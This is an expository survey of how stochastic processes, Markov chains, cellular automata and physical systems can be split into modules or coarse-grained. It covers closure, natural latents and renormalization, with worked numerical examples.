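Ehrlich and colleagues study agents that exchange signals in a loop, where each agent's output is the other's input and an observer sees both outputs. They describe each agent as a transducer, which is a hidden Markov model that also takes an input at each step. They prove that the loop's update table is a tensor product with one factor per agent, provided that the signal in transit counts as part of one agent's state. The signal has to count because it carries memory. Two agents with no memory of their own can produce a process with memory if one copies its input and the other responds to it.

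Their universality theorem shows that any process with two observed streams, x and y, is the output of some loop of this kind. At each step, the probability of the next pair, given the past, equals the probability of the next y, given the past, times the probability of the next x, given the past and that y. One agent can therefore generate y and the other x. The proof doesn't limit the agents' memory, so each may have to store the entire history. The requirement of two streams is also weak, since anyone can relabel nine tokens as pairs of three-valued symbols.

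We therefore learn almost nothing about a process from the existence of a split. The important quantity is the number of dimensions the split saves. If both agents have three memory states and the stored signal has three values, the joint belief varies in 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions. Separate beliefs need 10: 2 for the first agent and 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 for the second, which also holds the signal. The saving grows quickly with more agents. Ehrlich and colleagues also consider a ring of agents that pass signals along as in the game of telephone. With five agents of this size, separate beliefs need 40 dimensions and the joint form needs 59,048.

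A split can also make a predictor larger. Suppose both streams always show the same symbol, emitted by a single three-state machine. A belief about that machine's state varies in 2 dimensions. If we instead describe the process as a loop in which one agent contains the machine and the other copies its output, the formula gives 8 dimensions. The count also depends on which agent's signal we store. For a loop between a three-state agent with three outputs and a two-state agent with two outputs, the count is 5 if the two-state agent's state includes the signal and 9 if the three-state agent's state does.

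### Hiding part of the output

Recording less of a process doesn't necessarily make it simpler to predict. Suppose the two dealers announce only their total number of heads. If the players start with even odds on every coin and hear "one", they know that one dealer threw tails, which suggests a fair coin, but they don't know which dealer. Each coin is now fair with probability 0.576. If the players kept separate beliefs about the coins, they would multiply these probabilities and get a 33.2 percent chance that both are fair, but the correct figure is 29.6 percent. The update table for "one" is the sum of the tables for heads–tails and tails–heads, so it fails in the same way as the table for a noisy token.

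Ehrlich and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They built a loop of two agents, each with five internal states and three outputs. Each input selects one of three ways to shuffle the receiving agent's states, with a little randomness. The output shows only which of three groups the new state belongs to. They then calculated the exact beliefs along 1,536 sequences and counted the principal components, the directions of greatest variation, needed to account for 95 percent of the variance.

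An observer who saw both agents' outputs needed 8 components to store the beliefs separately. When either agent's outputs were hidden, the joint belief no longer split, and the observer needed 22. In five randomly drawn versions of the loop, the count was always 8 with both outputs visible and 18 to 22 with one hidden. These counts leave out small variations. The full spaces have 18 dimensions for the separate beliefs and 74 for the joint belief.

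Hiding an output removes the option of storing the beliefs in two parts. It doesn't make them more varied, since the fully observed beliefs would also take 23 components if they were stored jointly. The observer who sees one stream needs a higher-dimensional memory, even though it forecasts only three symbols instead of nine. Whether a process is modular therefore depends on which of its variables we record, and recording less detail can make the process harder to split into parts.

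### Taking a large model apart step by step

In a network without feedback, it is safe to hide an output that no other part uses. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to split a large transducer into a network of small ones. The method removes one module at a time, starting with those that nothing else depends on.

Splitting the predictor into modules requires a test for whether one group of variables could be the input of a module and another group its output. A module can't react to inputs it hasn't received yet. Boyd and colleagues therefore measure, at each step, how much information the past outputs carry about future inputs once the past inputs are known. They add this up over time and call the total acausality. If it is zero, some transducer turns the inputs into the outputs.

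Suppose one series consists of fair coin tosses and a second repeats it one step later. With the tosses as input, acausality is zero. With the copy as input, each step adds one bit of acausality, because the latest toss determines the copy's next symbol. We therefore infer that the tosses are upstream of the copy. If the copy had no delay, acausality would be zero in both directions, and we couldn't tell from the data which series came first.

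When the hidden states are also known, Boyd and colleagues use a stricter test, which they call intransducibility. It checks whether the past helps predict a module's future states and outputs once its present state and future inputs are known. If it doesn't, the proposed state contains all the memory the module needs. Their algorithm finds the smallest group of outputs and hidden states that passes, removes it, and repeats the search on the rest. They compare this to factoring an integer into primes, with intransducibility in the role of the remainder.

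An imaginary Mars rover illustrates the procedure. Its observed variables are motor and heater commands, camera images, sunlight, outside temperature, inside temperature and battery voltage. Its hidden variables are its position, the weather, the battery's charge and the true inside temperature.

The algorithm first removes the camera and position together as a navigation module, because the images depend only on where the rover has driven. It can't remove the battery alone, because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature, or temperature alone, because the heater depends on the battery, so it removes the two as one module. It then removes weather, which depends on nothing the rover does, leaving only the commands. An engineer could then keep only the navigation module for a daytime drive on which power and temperature are not a concern, and drop that module at night when the rover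 is parked.

Boyd and colleagues also proved that combining the smallest predictors of the modules gives the smallest predictor of the whole network. An analyst can therefore infer each module's causal states separately, which takes much less data than inferring every combination of them.

Boyd and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's practical limits. Several groups may tie for smallest, and choosing differently among them can lead to different networks. The tests require joint probabilities over long histories, which are rarely available, and Boyd and colleagues did not try the method on data. The method also excludes feedback, so it leaves the battery and the heater in one block that Ehrlich and colleagues could describe as two agents in a loop.

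The method sorts only variables that someone has already separated, which is its most serious limit for a language-like process. It could sort the five symbol streams in the process that Shai and colleagues built, but an analyst would first have to recover those streams from the merged tokens.

### Nearly separate parts

The parts of a real system are rarely exactly independent. If we picked four joint probabilities at random, the chance that they would satisfy the product equation exactly is zero. A weaker property is more common. Herbert Simon (1962) named it near-decomposability in *The Architecture of Complexity*, building on work he had published with Albert Ando a year earlier. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Each group then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others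 only through their totals or averages.

Simon's example is a perfectly insulated building. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in a few hours, but those of different rooms take days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

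A chain of four states, A1, A2, B1 and B2, gives a numerical example of the same behaviour. At each step, the chain switches between A1 and A2, or between B1 and B2, with probability 0.2. The only link between the pairs is between A2 and B1, which the chain crosses with probability 0.01 in either direction. If the chain starts in A1, its state probabilities change as follows.

| Steps | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
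|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 49.1% | 47.4% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 34.9% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| 500 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The relaxation time is the number of steps in which a difference shrinks to about 37 percent of its size. It is about 2 steps for differences within a pair and 102 steps for the difference between the pairs. For a forecast a few steps ahead, we can ignore the other pair. After about ten steps, the two states of a pair are almost equally likely, and we need only the total probability of each pair. A model that tracks only these totals switches pairs with probability 0.005 at each step, because the chain spends about half its time in the state next to the other pair. The model's relaxation time is 99.5 steps, an error of less than 3 percent.

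The table also describes four cubicles that exchange heat at these rates. If A1 starts 100 degrees warmer than the rest, the percentages are the excess temperatures in degrees. Both pairs of cubicles exist at once, like the two dealers, whereas the chain is always in one pair of states or the other. A nearly decomposable table can therefore describe either weakly linked parts or a single part that rarely changes its mode of behaviour. The predictor splits into separate parts only in the first case.

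### Why evolved systems might have parts

Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, but he believed they were common in nature. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts and have a 1 percent chance of being interrupted each time they add a part. When Tempus is interrupted, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, then joins them ten at a time, so an interruption undoes only the assembly he is working on. Simon calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. He argued that among complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve," because evolution also assembles things with frequent interruptions.

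Suppose a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who has to find the whole combination at once needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500, because he can settle each dial separately and the possibilities add instead of multiplying. A factored belief gives a reduction for the same reason.

According to MIT teaching notes, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch objected that Simon's watchmaker calculation is wrong, although the answer is off by only a factor of two. The standard formula for an unbroken run of successes confirms this, giving about 2.3 million parts added per finished watch for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of roughly 2,000. The correction hardly affects the argument, and Simon himself told readers not to take the number seriously, since real parts don't arrive at a constant rate.

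A larger problem is that the watchmaker story doesn't establish near-decomposability. It shows why stable parts help while something is being built, but not that the parts will interact weakly once it is finished. The gears of a working watch, for example, are tightly coupled. Simon claimed only that at least some hierarchies are nearly decomposable. He supported this with examples such as molecules, whose internal bonds are much stronger than the forces between them, and organizations, where most people deal regularly with only a few others.

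In his introduction to a 2005 reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, Paul Cilliers objects that complex systems also have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon merely hopes these matter less. One of Simon's own examples supports the objection. An economy looks nearly decomposable because the price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods and some overall averages, but Simon had to make an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most industries at once.

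## Testing whether a coarser description predicts itself

Simon's building needs only one thermometer per room because the rooms' average temperatures are almost enough to forecast how those averages will change. A coarse description has closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the full detail would. Closure is easiest to check in a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one.

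### Merging the states of a Markov chain

Suppose a chain has three states and we record only whether it is in state 1. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next move.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| State 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

States 2 and 3 behave differently, but both lead to state 1 with probability 0.3. The chance of leaving the merged state therefore doesn't depend on which of the two the chain is in, so the coarse record is itself a Markov chain with two states. In general, merging states into groups gives a Markov chain if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. Mathematicians call a chain lumpable if some grouping meets this condition.

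Now suppose the row for state 3 is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6. The chain always enters the merged state through state 2, so its chance of leaving is 0.3 at first. If it stays for a step, it may have moved to state 3, where it is less likely to leave, so the chance falls to 0.243. If it stays for another step, the chance falls to 0.217, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 but never reaches it. An observer of the coarse record has to count how many steps the chain has stayed, because each count gives a different forecast. The coarse record therefore has infinitely many causal states, although the full chain has only three. Leaving out detail can increase the memory a predictor needs, just as hiding one agent's output did in the previous section.

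The chain of two pairs in that section also fails the test, though only slightly. State A2 can cross to the other pair but A1 can't, so the model that tracked only the pairs was slightly off.

### Informational, causal and computational closure

Most processes are not Markov chains in the variables we record, so we need a more general test. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of closure, using software as its model. When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers, not on the motion of particular electrons in the chip.

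- A description has informational closure if its past carries as much information about its future as the detailed past does.
- Causal closure compares two ways of predicting the coarse future. One is the epsilon-machine of the coarse record. The other groups detailed pasts that give the same forecast of the coarse future. The description is causally closed if the two sets of states match one to one.
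- Computational closure compares the epsilon-machines of the detailed and coarse processes. It holds if the detailed causal state always determines the coarse one, so that we can get the coarse machine by merging states of the detailed machine.

Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent. The coarse past is a function of the detailed past, so it can't be more informative about the coarse future. If it is equally informative, the coarse causal states capture every distinction that matters for the coarse future and no others, so they match the states built from detailed pasts. The term "causal" needs some caution, however, because matching states don't guarantee that we can control the coarse future by setting coarse variables unless the detailed description includes everything that affects the system.

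If the coarse description is a function of the present detailed state, informational closure implies computational closure, but the converse is false. Rosas and colleagues give a counterexample that amounts to a series of fair coin tosses, each decided one step in advance. A four-state chain stores the current toss and the next one, and the coarse record shows only the current toss. The record has a single causal state, which merging all the states of the detailed machine produces, so it is computationally closed. But anyone who could see the full chain would know the next toss, so the record isn't informationally closed. We therefore have to test for informational closure to find out whether hidden detail would improve a forecast.

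The Ehrenfest model of a gas passes all three tests. It has two connected chambers and, in one version, 40 molecules. At each step, we pick a molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. A full description records which chamber each molecule is in and has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while the number of molecules in the left chamber has only 41. If 30 molecules are on the left and q is 0.5, the count falls with probability 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.375 and rises with probability 0.125, whichever 30 they are. The current count is enough to predict later counts probabilistically from any starting arrangement because the molecules are interchangeable. If one molecule moved less readily than the rest, the forecast would also depend on which chamber it was in.

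Rosas and colleagues also show that the energy of a set of magnetic spins is closed if swapping any two spins leaves the energy unchanged. This symmetry holds when every spin interacts equally with every other, but not in a magnet whose spins mainly affect their neighbours. Their Hopfield network, a simple model of associative memory, doesn't need this symmetry. Each neuron responds to the others only through how closely the network's present state matches each stored pattern, so the current values of a handful of similarity scores predict their future values as well as the state of every neuron would.

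Checking a proposed grouping is much easier than finding one, because even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Rosas and colleagues suggest using existing methods to search for lumpable groupings of the causal states, but they concede that the main obstacle is estimating a large epsilon-machine from data.

### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

We know the exact rule of a cellular automaton, so we don't need to estimate anything. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for coarse versions of all 256 elementary rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). Their procedure has three steps.

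1. Choose a block size N and divide the row into blocks of N cells. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the three blocks fully determine the new contents of the middle one.
2. Choose a map that assigns a coarse value to each possible block. With two coarse values, there are 16 possible maps for blocks of two cells and 65,536 for blocks of four.
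3. Check that updating and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining and then updating. This requires that whenever two sets of three blocks have the same three coarse values, their new middle blocks also share a coarse value. If the map passes, these results make up the table of the coarse rule.

The check covers every set of three blocks, so a map that passes works for every starting row. One step of the coarse rule then replaces N steps of the original.

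We can do this by hand for Rule 90, where each new cell is the sum of its two neighbours, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. After two steps, each cell is the sum of the cells two places to its left and right, because its own value enters twice and cancels. So if three neighbouring pairs are ab, cd and ef, the middle pair becomes a+e, b+f. We define the coarse value of a pair as the sum of its two cells. The new coarse value of the middle pair is then (a+b) + (e+f), the sum of the coarse values on either side, so the coarse rule is also Rule 90.

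For example, the pairs 10, 01 and 11 have the coarse values 1, 1 and 0, so the coarse rule gives 1 + 0 = 1 for the middle pair. Running the original rule for two steps turns the middle pair into 01, whose coarse value is also 1.

A map that assigns 1 to a pair only if both its cells are 1 fails. The pairs 00, 00, 00 and the pairs 01, 00, 10 both have coarse values 0, 0, 0, but after two steps the middle pair is 00 in the first case and 11 in the second. The coarse values therefore don't determine their own future. Keeping only the first cell of each pair works and also gives Rule 90. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded from such cases that the system determines which maps are valid, but the observer chooses among them.

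Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They tried every map from blocks of two, three and four cells to two coarse values, and also tried some larger blocks and coarse cells with more values. The other 16 rules were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they only lacked the computing power to find suitable maps for these.

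Song and Grochow (2020) extended the exhaustive search to blocks of seven cells, for which there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ maps, in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*. They ran it on a laptop by building each map one block at a time and abandoning it at the first contradiction. They found 56 new coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six cells. Twenty rules, including the same 16, still had none. No one has proved that these 16 have no coarse version at any larger block size.

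Some coarse versions are much simpler than the original. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. If we divide its row into triples and count a triple as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the coarse rule is Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Blocks of 1s therefore shrink steadily from both ends. Changing a single cell of Rule 146 can alter the detailed pattern without limit, but it never affects the coarse row if the triples' coarse values stay the same.

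Rule 110 can imitate a general-purpose computer, but it also has a simple coarse version. Working backwards through its table shows that no row can produce the sequence 01010, so this sequence can appear only in the starting row. If we map 01010 to 1 and every other block of five cells to 0, the coarse row is all 0s after one coarse step and stays that way.

Israeli and Goldenfeld considered this example trivial and looked for a better one. They chose a 14-valued automaton, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, that can simulate every other cellular automaton. Albert and Culik had left part of its rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks so that the cell stays unchanged in those cases. When each block of two cells is replaced by one coarse cell with four possible values, the coarse rule simply copies every coarse cell at every step. The coarse description tracks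 only three kinds of lasting structure. A process without a shortcut can therefore have a coarse description that is easy to predict.

Rule 110 also has coarse versions that keep everything relevant to its later behaviour, but they do little to simplify it. Of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, two always have the same later effects, so the coarse rule can merge them and use 63 values. With blocks of 12 cells, 1,131 of the 4,096 values are unnecessary, but the resulting rule is still as complex as the original.

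### Closed but trivial descriptions

A description can be closed because it leaves almost nothing to predict. If we map every block to 0, the coarse row never changes, so the description passes every test. Israeli and Goldenfeld exclude that map, as do Song and Grochow, but the map that simplifies Rule 110 differs from it in only one of 32 blocks. Of the 56 coarse-grainings that Song and Grochow added, 32 lead to Rule 0 or Rule 255, which set every cell to the same value at the first step. Another 12 lead to Rule 204, which copies the row unchanged. The number of rules with a coarse version is therefore a poor guide to how many have a useful one.

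Even with the coarse version of Rule 146, there is little to predict if the row starts at random, because almost every coarse cell soon becomes 0. A triple is all 1s with probability 1/8. A coarse cell is still 1 after one coarse step only if it and both its neighbours began as 1, which has probability 1/512. After two steps, the probability falls to 1/32,768. The coarse description is informative only for starting rows with long stretches of 1s.

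Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is also informationally closed, since nothing in the rest of the system helps to predict it. They suggest checking the coarse description's epsilon-machine, which has a single state if the description is trivial in this sense. Their example is parity, which records whether the number of 1s is even or odd in a row of cells whose ends are joined to form a ring. Under Rule 150, each new cell is the sum of three old ones, so every old cell counts three times in the new total and the parity never changes. Under Rule 60, every old cell counts twice, so the parity is always even after the first step. Parity is closed under both rules, but it stores a bit about the starting row only under Rule 150.

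Still, a description with several causal states may leave out what we want to know. The parity of a long row under Rule 150 remains the same for a million steps, but we can't work out the value of any particular cell from it. Closure also doesn't mean the large-scale behaviour is surprising. The review *Emergence* (2025) questions how closure relates to novelty, one way to define emergence (the appearance of large-scale behaviour from many interacting parts).

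To test whether a description is useful, we first name the quantity we care about. We start with the coarsest grouping of states that determines this quantity and apply the lumpability test. If the states in a group have different probabilities of moving to some other group, we split the group and test again. The splitting ends with the smallest closed description that determines the quantity, though this may be the full description.

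Suppose we want to know whether the first three-state chain above is in state 1. We group states 2 and 3 together, and this grouping passes the test immediately. If we want to know whether the chain is in state 2, we start by grouping states 1 and 3. But state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.5, while state 3 leads to it with probability 0.1, so we have to split them, which gives us the full chain again.

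When only the full description passes the test, we can measure how much predictive accuracy a coarser one loses. Someone who knows only that the chain is now in state 2 or 3 would give it a 37 percent chance of being in state 2 next. The correct chance is 50 percent if the chain is now in state 2 and 10 percent if it is in state 3.

### Variables that different predictors share

If several coarse descriptions of a system are valid, two predictors might choose different ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is that many kinds of minds in the same environment will nevertheless arrive at much the same high-level concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a narrower result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to what they will observe but explain it with different latent variables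 (variables they don't observe directly).

The result concerns two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements of two distant parts of a gas. A latent variable satisfies the mediation condition if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value. It satisfies the redundancy condition if either observation alone determines its value. A natural latent satisfies both. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because we can estimate it from either part, and once we know it, the positions of molecules in one part provide almost no information about those in the other.

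Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. The exact case has a short proof. If a variable is redundant, we can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and always get the same answer. Once we know a mediating variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so the mediating variable fixes the value of the redundant one.

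If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. If both are natural latents, each determines the other. Only a natural latent guarantees Alice that any mediating variable Bob chooses will determine hers. Bob can use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must satisfy the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

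The result also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. Both batches usually have the same majority result. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

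We can apply the same conditions to the past and future of a process. The causal state always satisfies mediation, because once we know it, the rest of the past adds nothing to the forecast. It satisfies redundancy only if we can also determine it from the future, which requires zero crypticity. The even process has zero crypticity, so its causal state is an exact natural latent, but the golden mean process has no exact natural latent.

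For the even process, any hidden variable that separates the past from the future must determine the causal state. This result goes further than Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem, which covers only predictors whose state an observer can work out from the past.

Many pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10 percent of the time. All four combinations can occur, so only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly, and a constant doesn't explain why the two usually agree. Using X₁ as an approximate natural latent leaves an error of 0.469 bits, almost half of the one bit it contains.

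Whether the pair is approximately a natural latent also depends on the time between observations. In the chain of two pairs, let X₁ be the present state and X₂ the state some steps later. After ten steps, the chain is in the same pair about 95 percent of the time, and its position within the pair is almost independent of where it started, so the pair is a fair approximation to a natural latent. After one step, X₂ still depends too much on the exact starting state for the pair to mediate between X₁ and X₂. After 100 steps, the chain is in its original pair only about 68 percent of the time, so redundancy fails.

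There is a large gap between this theorem and the natural abstraction hypothesis. Even when Bob's variable determines Alice's, extracting hers from his could take a great deal of computation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which of their words refer to which natural latents. They also expect that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that satisfy mediation, but they do not prove this.

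Babies learn words from a few examples, and separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations. Both observations have been cited as evidence that concepts converge, but the networks could be similar because they learn from much the same human writing and photographs. The theorem can't settle this, since it assumes that the agents make the same predictions and divide their observations in the same way.

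A comment in the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the persistence of information as evidence of a natural abstraction, but suggests that usefulness will explain more. Persistence alone is not enough. The parity of a row never changes under Rule 150, but knowing all but one of the cells gives no information about the parity, so it fails the test of redundancy between parts of the row.

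Two further objections appear in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*. The first is that the theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy but has no such guarantee if the agents only approximately agree about their observations. Someone replying concedes this and mentions, as a partial workaround, a version of the theory based on Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction using computer programs. The second objection is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. For example, a camera may not record enough to tell whether a patient is in pain, and then the pain is not a natural latent of the images, however accurately two systems predict them.

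## Renormalization and why some large-scale descriptions need few parameters

Gases made of very different molecules obey nearly the same large-scale laws, and a few numbers are enough to describe each gas at that scale. Renormalization, a method from statistical physics, explains why this is true of many systems with a huge number of interacting parts. If a coarse description has closure, its future can be predicted from its current state without finer details, but the rule for doing so may still be complicated. Renormalization repeats the coarse-graining many times and tracks how the rule's parameters change, which shows which ones still matter at large scale.

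In 1966, Leo Kadanoff proposed grouping the neighbouring atoms of a magnet into blocks and treating each block as one larger atom. In the early 1970s, Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a general method of calculation that repeats the same three steps.

1. Remove fine detail, for example by replacing each block with one variable or keeping only every second variable. Add up the probabilities of all the detailed arrangements that look the same afterwards.
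2. Rescale distances so that neighbouring variables are again one unit apart.
3. Write the new probabilities in the same form as the old ones and read off the new parameters.

The parameters change from round to round, tracing a path that physicists call a flow. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) points out that there is no agreed definition of a renormalization scheme. The paper requires, among other things, that each step be computable and that the coarse system stay in the same phase as the original (ice and water, for example, are different phases).

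### A chain of spins

The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet. In one dimension, it is a row of spins that each point up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to point the same way. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to a product with one factor for each neighbouring pair, e^K if the two spins match and e^−K if they differ. The coupling K is larger at lower temperatures.

Suppose we remove a spin that sits between two others. If its neighbours agree with each other, the middle spin either agrees with both, which contributes a factor of e^2K, or differs from both, which contributes e^−2K. The sum is 2 cosh 2K. If the neighbours differ, the middle spin agrees with exactly one of them whichever way it points, and the sum is 2. Agreement between the two remaining spins is therefore favoured by a factor of cosh 2K. Direct neighbours with coupling K′ would favour agreement by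 a factor of e^2K′, so

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

If we remove every second spin in this way, the remaining spins form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. Four rounds starting from K = 1 give the following values.

| Spins kept | Coupling K | Chance that adjacent kept spins agree |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 88.1% |
| Every 2nd | 0.66 | 79.0% |
| Every 4th | 0.35 | 66.8% |
| Every 8th | 0.11 | 55.7% |
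| Every 16th | 0.013 | 50.6% |

Someone who sees only every sixteenth spin can treat those spins as independent coin tosses and lose about 0.0001 bits of predictive information per spin. Read from left to right, the spins form a two-state Markov chain, and each round of renormalization squares its transition table. The same repeated squaring provides a shortcut for forecasting a small hidden Markov model.

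### Fixed points and relevance

A fixed point is a set of parameter values that a round of renormalization leaves unchanged. We can find the chain's fixed points by following the probability p that adjacent spins differ. Two spins that are two places apart differ if exactly one of the two links between them joins unlike spins, so p′ = 2p(1−p). The fixed points are p = 0, where all spins agree, and p = ½, where they are independent.

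Near p = 0, each round roughly doubles p, so 0.001 becomes 0.002 and then 0.004. Near p = ½, a difference of 0.01 from ½ shrinks to 0.0002 in one round. Every chain with a finite coupling therefore looks random at a large enough scale, although a colder chain takes more rounds.

With several parameters, we approximate a round near a fixed point by a matrix that multiplies the parameters' differences from their fixed-point values. Its eigenvectors are the combinations of parameters that a round only stretches or shrinks. If each round makes the spacing b times as large, we write the stretching factor, or eigenvalue, as b^y. Physicists call a combination relevant if it grows (y > 0), irrelevant if it shrinks (y < 0), and marginal if y = 0. For the chain near p = 0, b and the eigenvalue are both 2, so y = 1.

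On a two-dimensional square grid, the Ising model also has a fixed point between order and randomness. A magnet slightly colder than its critical temperature flows towards order, and one slightly warmer flows towards randomness. At this fixed point, y is 1 for the difference from the critical temperature and 15/8 for an external magnetic field. Ten rounds with b = 2 therefore multiply a small temperature difference by about 1,000 and divide an irrelevant combination with y = −2 by about a million.

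These differences in growth explain universality, which means that different materials share large-scale laws. Two magnets may differ in their microscopic details, but if those details affect only irrelevant combinations, both flow towards the same fixed point. The eigenvalues at that point determine how their large-scale behaviour changes near the critical temperature. In the two-dimensional Ising model, for example, halving the distance from the critical temperature doubles the range over which spins are correlated. The same holds for every system that flows to this model's fixed point. The critical temperature isn't universal, so we still have to measure it or calculate it from the microscopic details.

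### Which parameters can data reveal?

A parameter that doesn't affect large-scale observations isn't needed to predict them and can't be inferred from them. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) measured how much parameters affect observations using Fisher information, which describes how much a small change in a parameter alters the probabilities of the data. If the Fisher information falls a hundredfold, estimating the parameter equally well takes a hundred times as much data.

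Their first model is a particle that hops along a line. Seven parameters give its chances of staying put or moving up to three places in either direction. After one step, the particle's distribution depends equally on all seven. After many steps, it depends mostly on three combinations of them: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, the average drift, and the diffusion constant, which measures how fast they spread. When the number of steps grows tenfold, the information about drift roughly triples and the information about the diffusion constant falls to about a third. The information about the next combination, which makes the distribution lopsided, falls by about 97 percent.

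Two hopping rules show the same effect. At each step, one particle moves one place left or right with equal probability. Another stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise moves two places in a random direction. After one step, their chances of being at the starting point are 0 and 75 percent. After 100 steps, they are 7.96 and 7.99 percent, because both rules have the same average movement and the same variance.

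Machta and colleagues also simulated a 64-by-64 Ising grid at its critical temperature. The model's 13 parameters were a magnetic field and couplings between nearby spins, and the data depended on all of them when every spin was visible. The researchers then hid half of the spins still visible in each round. Information about temperature and field hardly fell, but information about every other combination of parameters kept shrinking. According to their scaling formula, it falls by a factor of 2, 8 or 32 per round, depending on the combination.

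Machta and colleagues found a similar range of sensitivities in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside cells. Estimating the least important parameter combinations could require ten billion times as much data as estimating the most important one. But these models have no clear gap between microscopic and observed scales, so renormalization doesn't provide a systematic way to simplify them. An experiment designed to measure one parameter at a time would not show such a range.

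A description with few parameters may still have many variables. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's states from compressing its parameters, and renormalization can do either. Near the critical temperature, two parameters determine the statistics of a large magnet, but recording which regions currently point up can take a lot of memory. Having few parameters also doesn't guarantee a shortcut for predicting what a system will do. The cellular automaton Rule 110 has eight entries in its table, and the equations for flowing water need little more than its density and viscosity, yet turbulence is hard to forecast.

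### Choosing variables by what they reveal about distant regions

Kadanoff's blocks work well for a magnet because the majority direction summarizes a block well. In other systems, the right summary is far from obvious. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, look for a way to summarize a small region so that the summary shares as much information as possible with the rest of the system. They exclude a strip around the region, called the buffer, because otherwise the summary could capture short-range correlations.

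They trained neural networks to find such summaries from samples of a system, without giving them its equations. When the network had to summarize a two-by-two block of Ising spins with one variable, it gave all four spins equal weight, which reproduces Kadanoff's method. When allowed four variables, it copied the four spins.

A harder test used dimers, links that cover a grid so that every point belongs to exactly one link. Physicists know from a mathematical argument that the large-scale variables behave like electric fields and look nothing like individual links. The network found those fields. It also left out pairs of extra spins that Koch-Janusz and Ringel had added as noise, even though the pairs formed a regular pattern. A method that keeps whatever is most noticeable in the data could easily have kept them.

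Koch-Janusz and Ringel then ran up to four rounds on 128-by-128 Ising grids. They located the critical temperature to within 1 percent and estimated the exponent for the correlation range at 1.0 ± 0.15 (the exact value is 1). They also found that a standard network of the same type, trained only to reproduce its data, generally learned different variables. This contradicted an earlier claim that such networks carry out renormalization.

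Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, explain why the method works. They use the information bottleneck, which Still and colleagues use to trade memory of the past against prediction of the future, but they summarize one region of a system to predict a distant one. When the penalty on memory falls below a threshold, the best summary starts to carry information. Gordon and colleagues proved that at this point the summary depends on the first region only through the most relevant quantity in the renormalization sense. In the Ising model at its critical temperature, this quantity is the magnetization, the balance of up and down spins.

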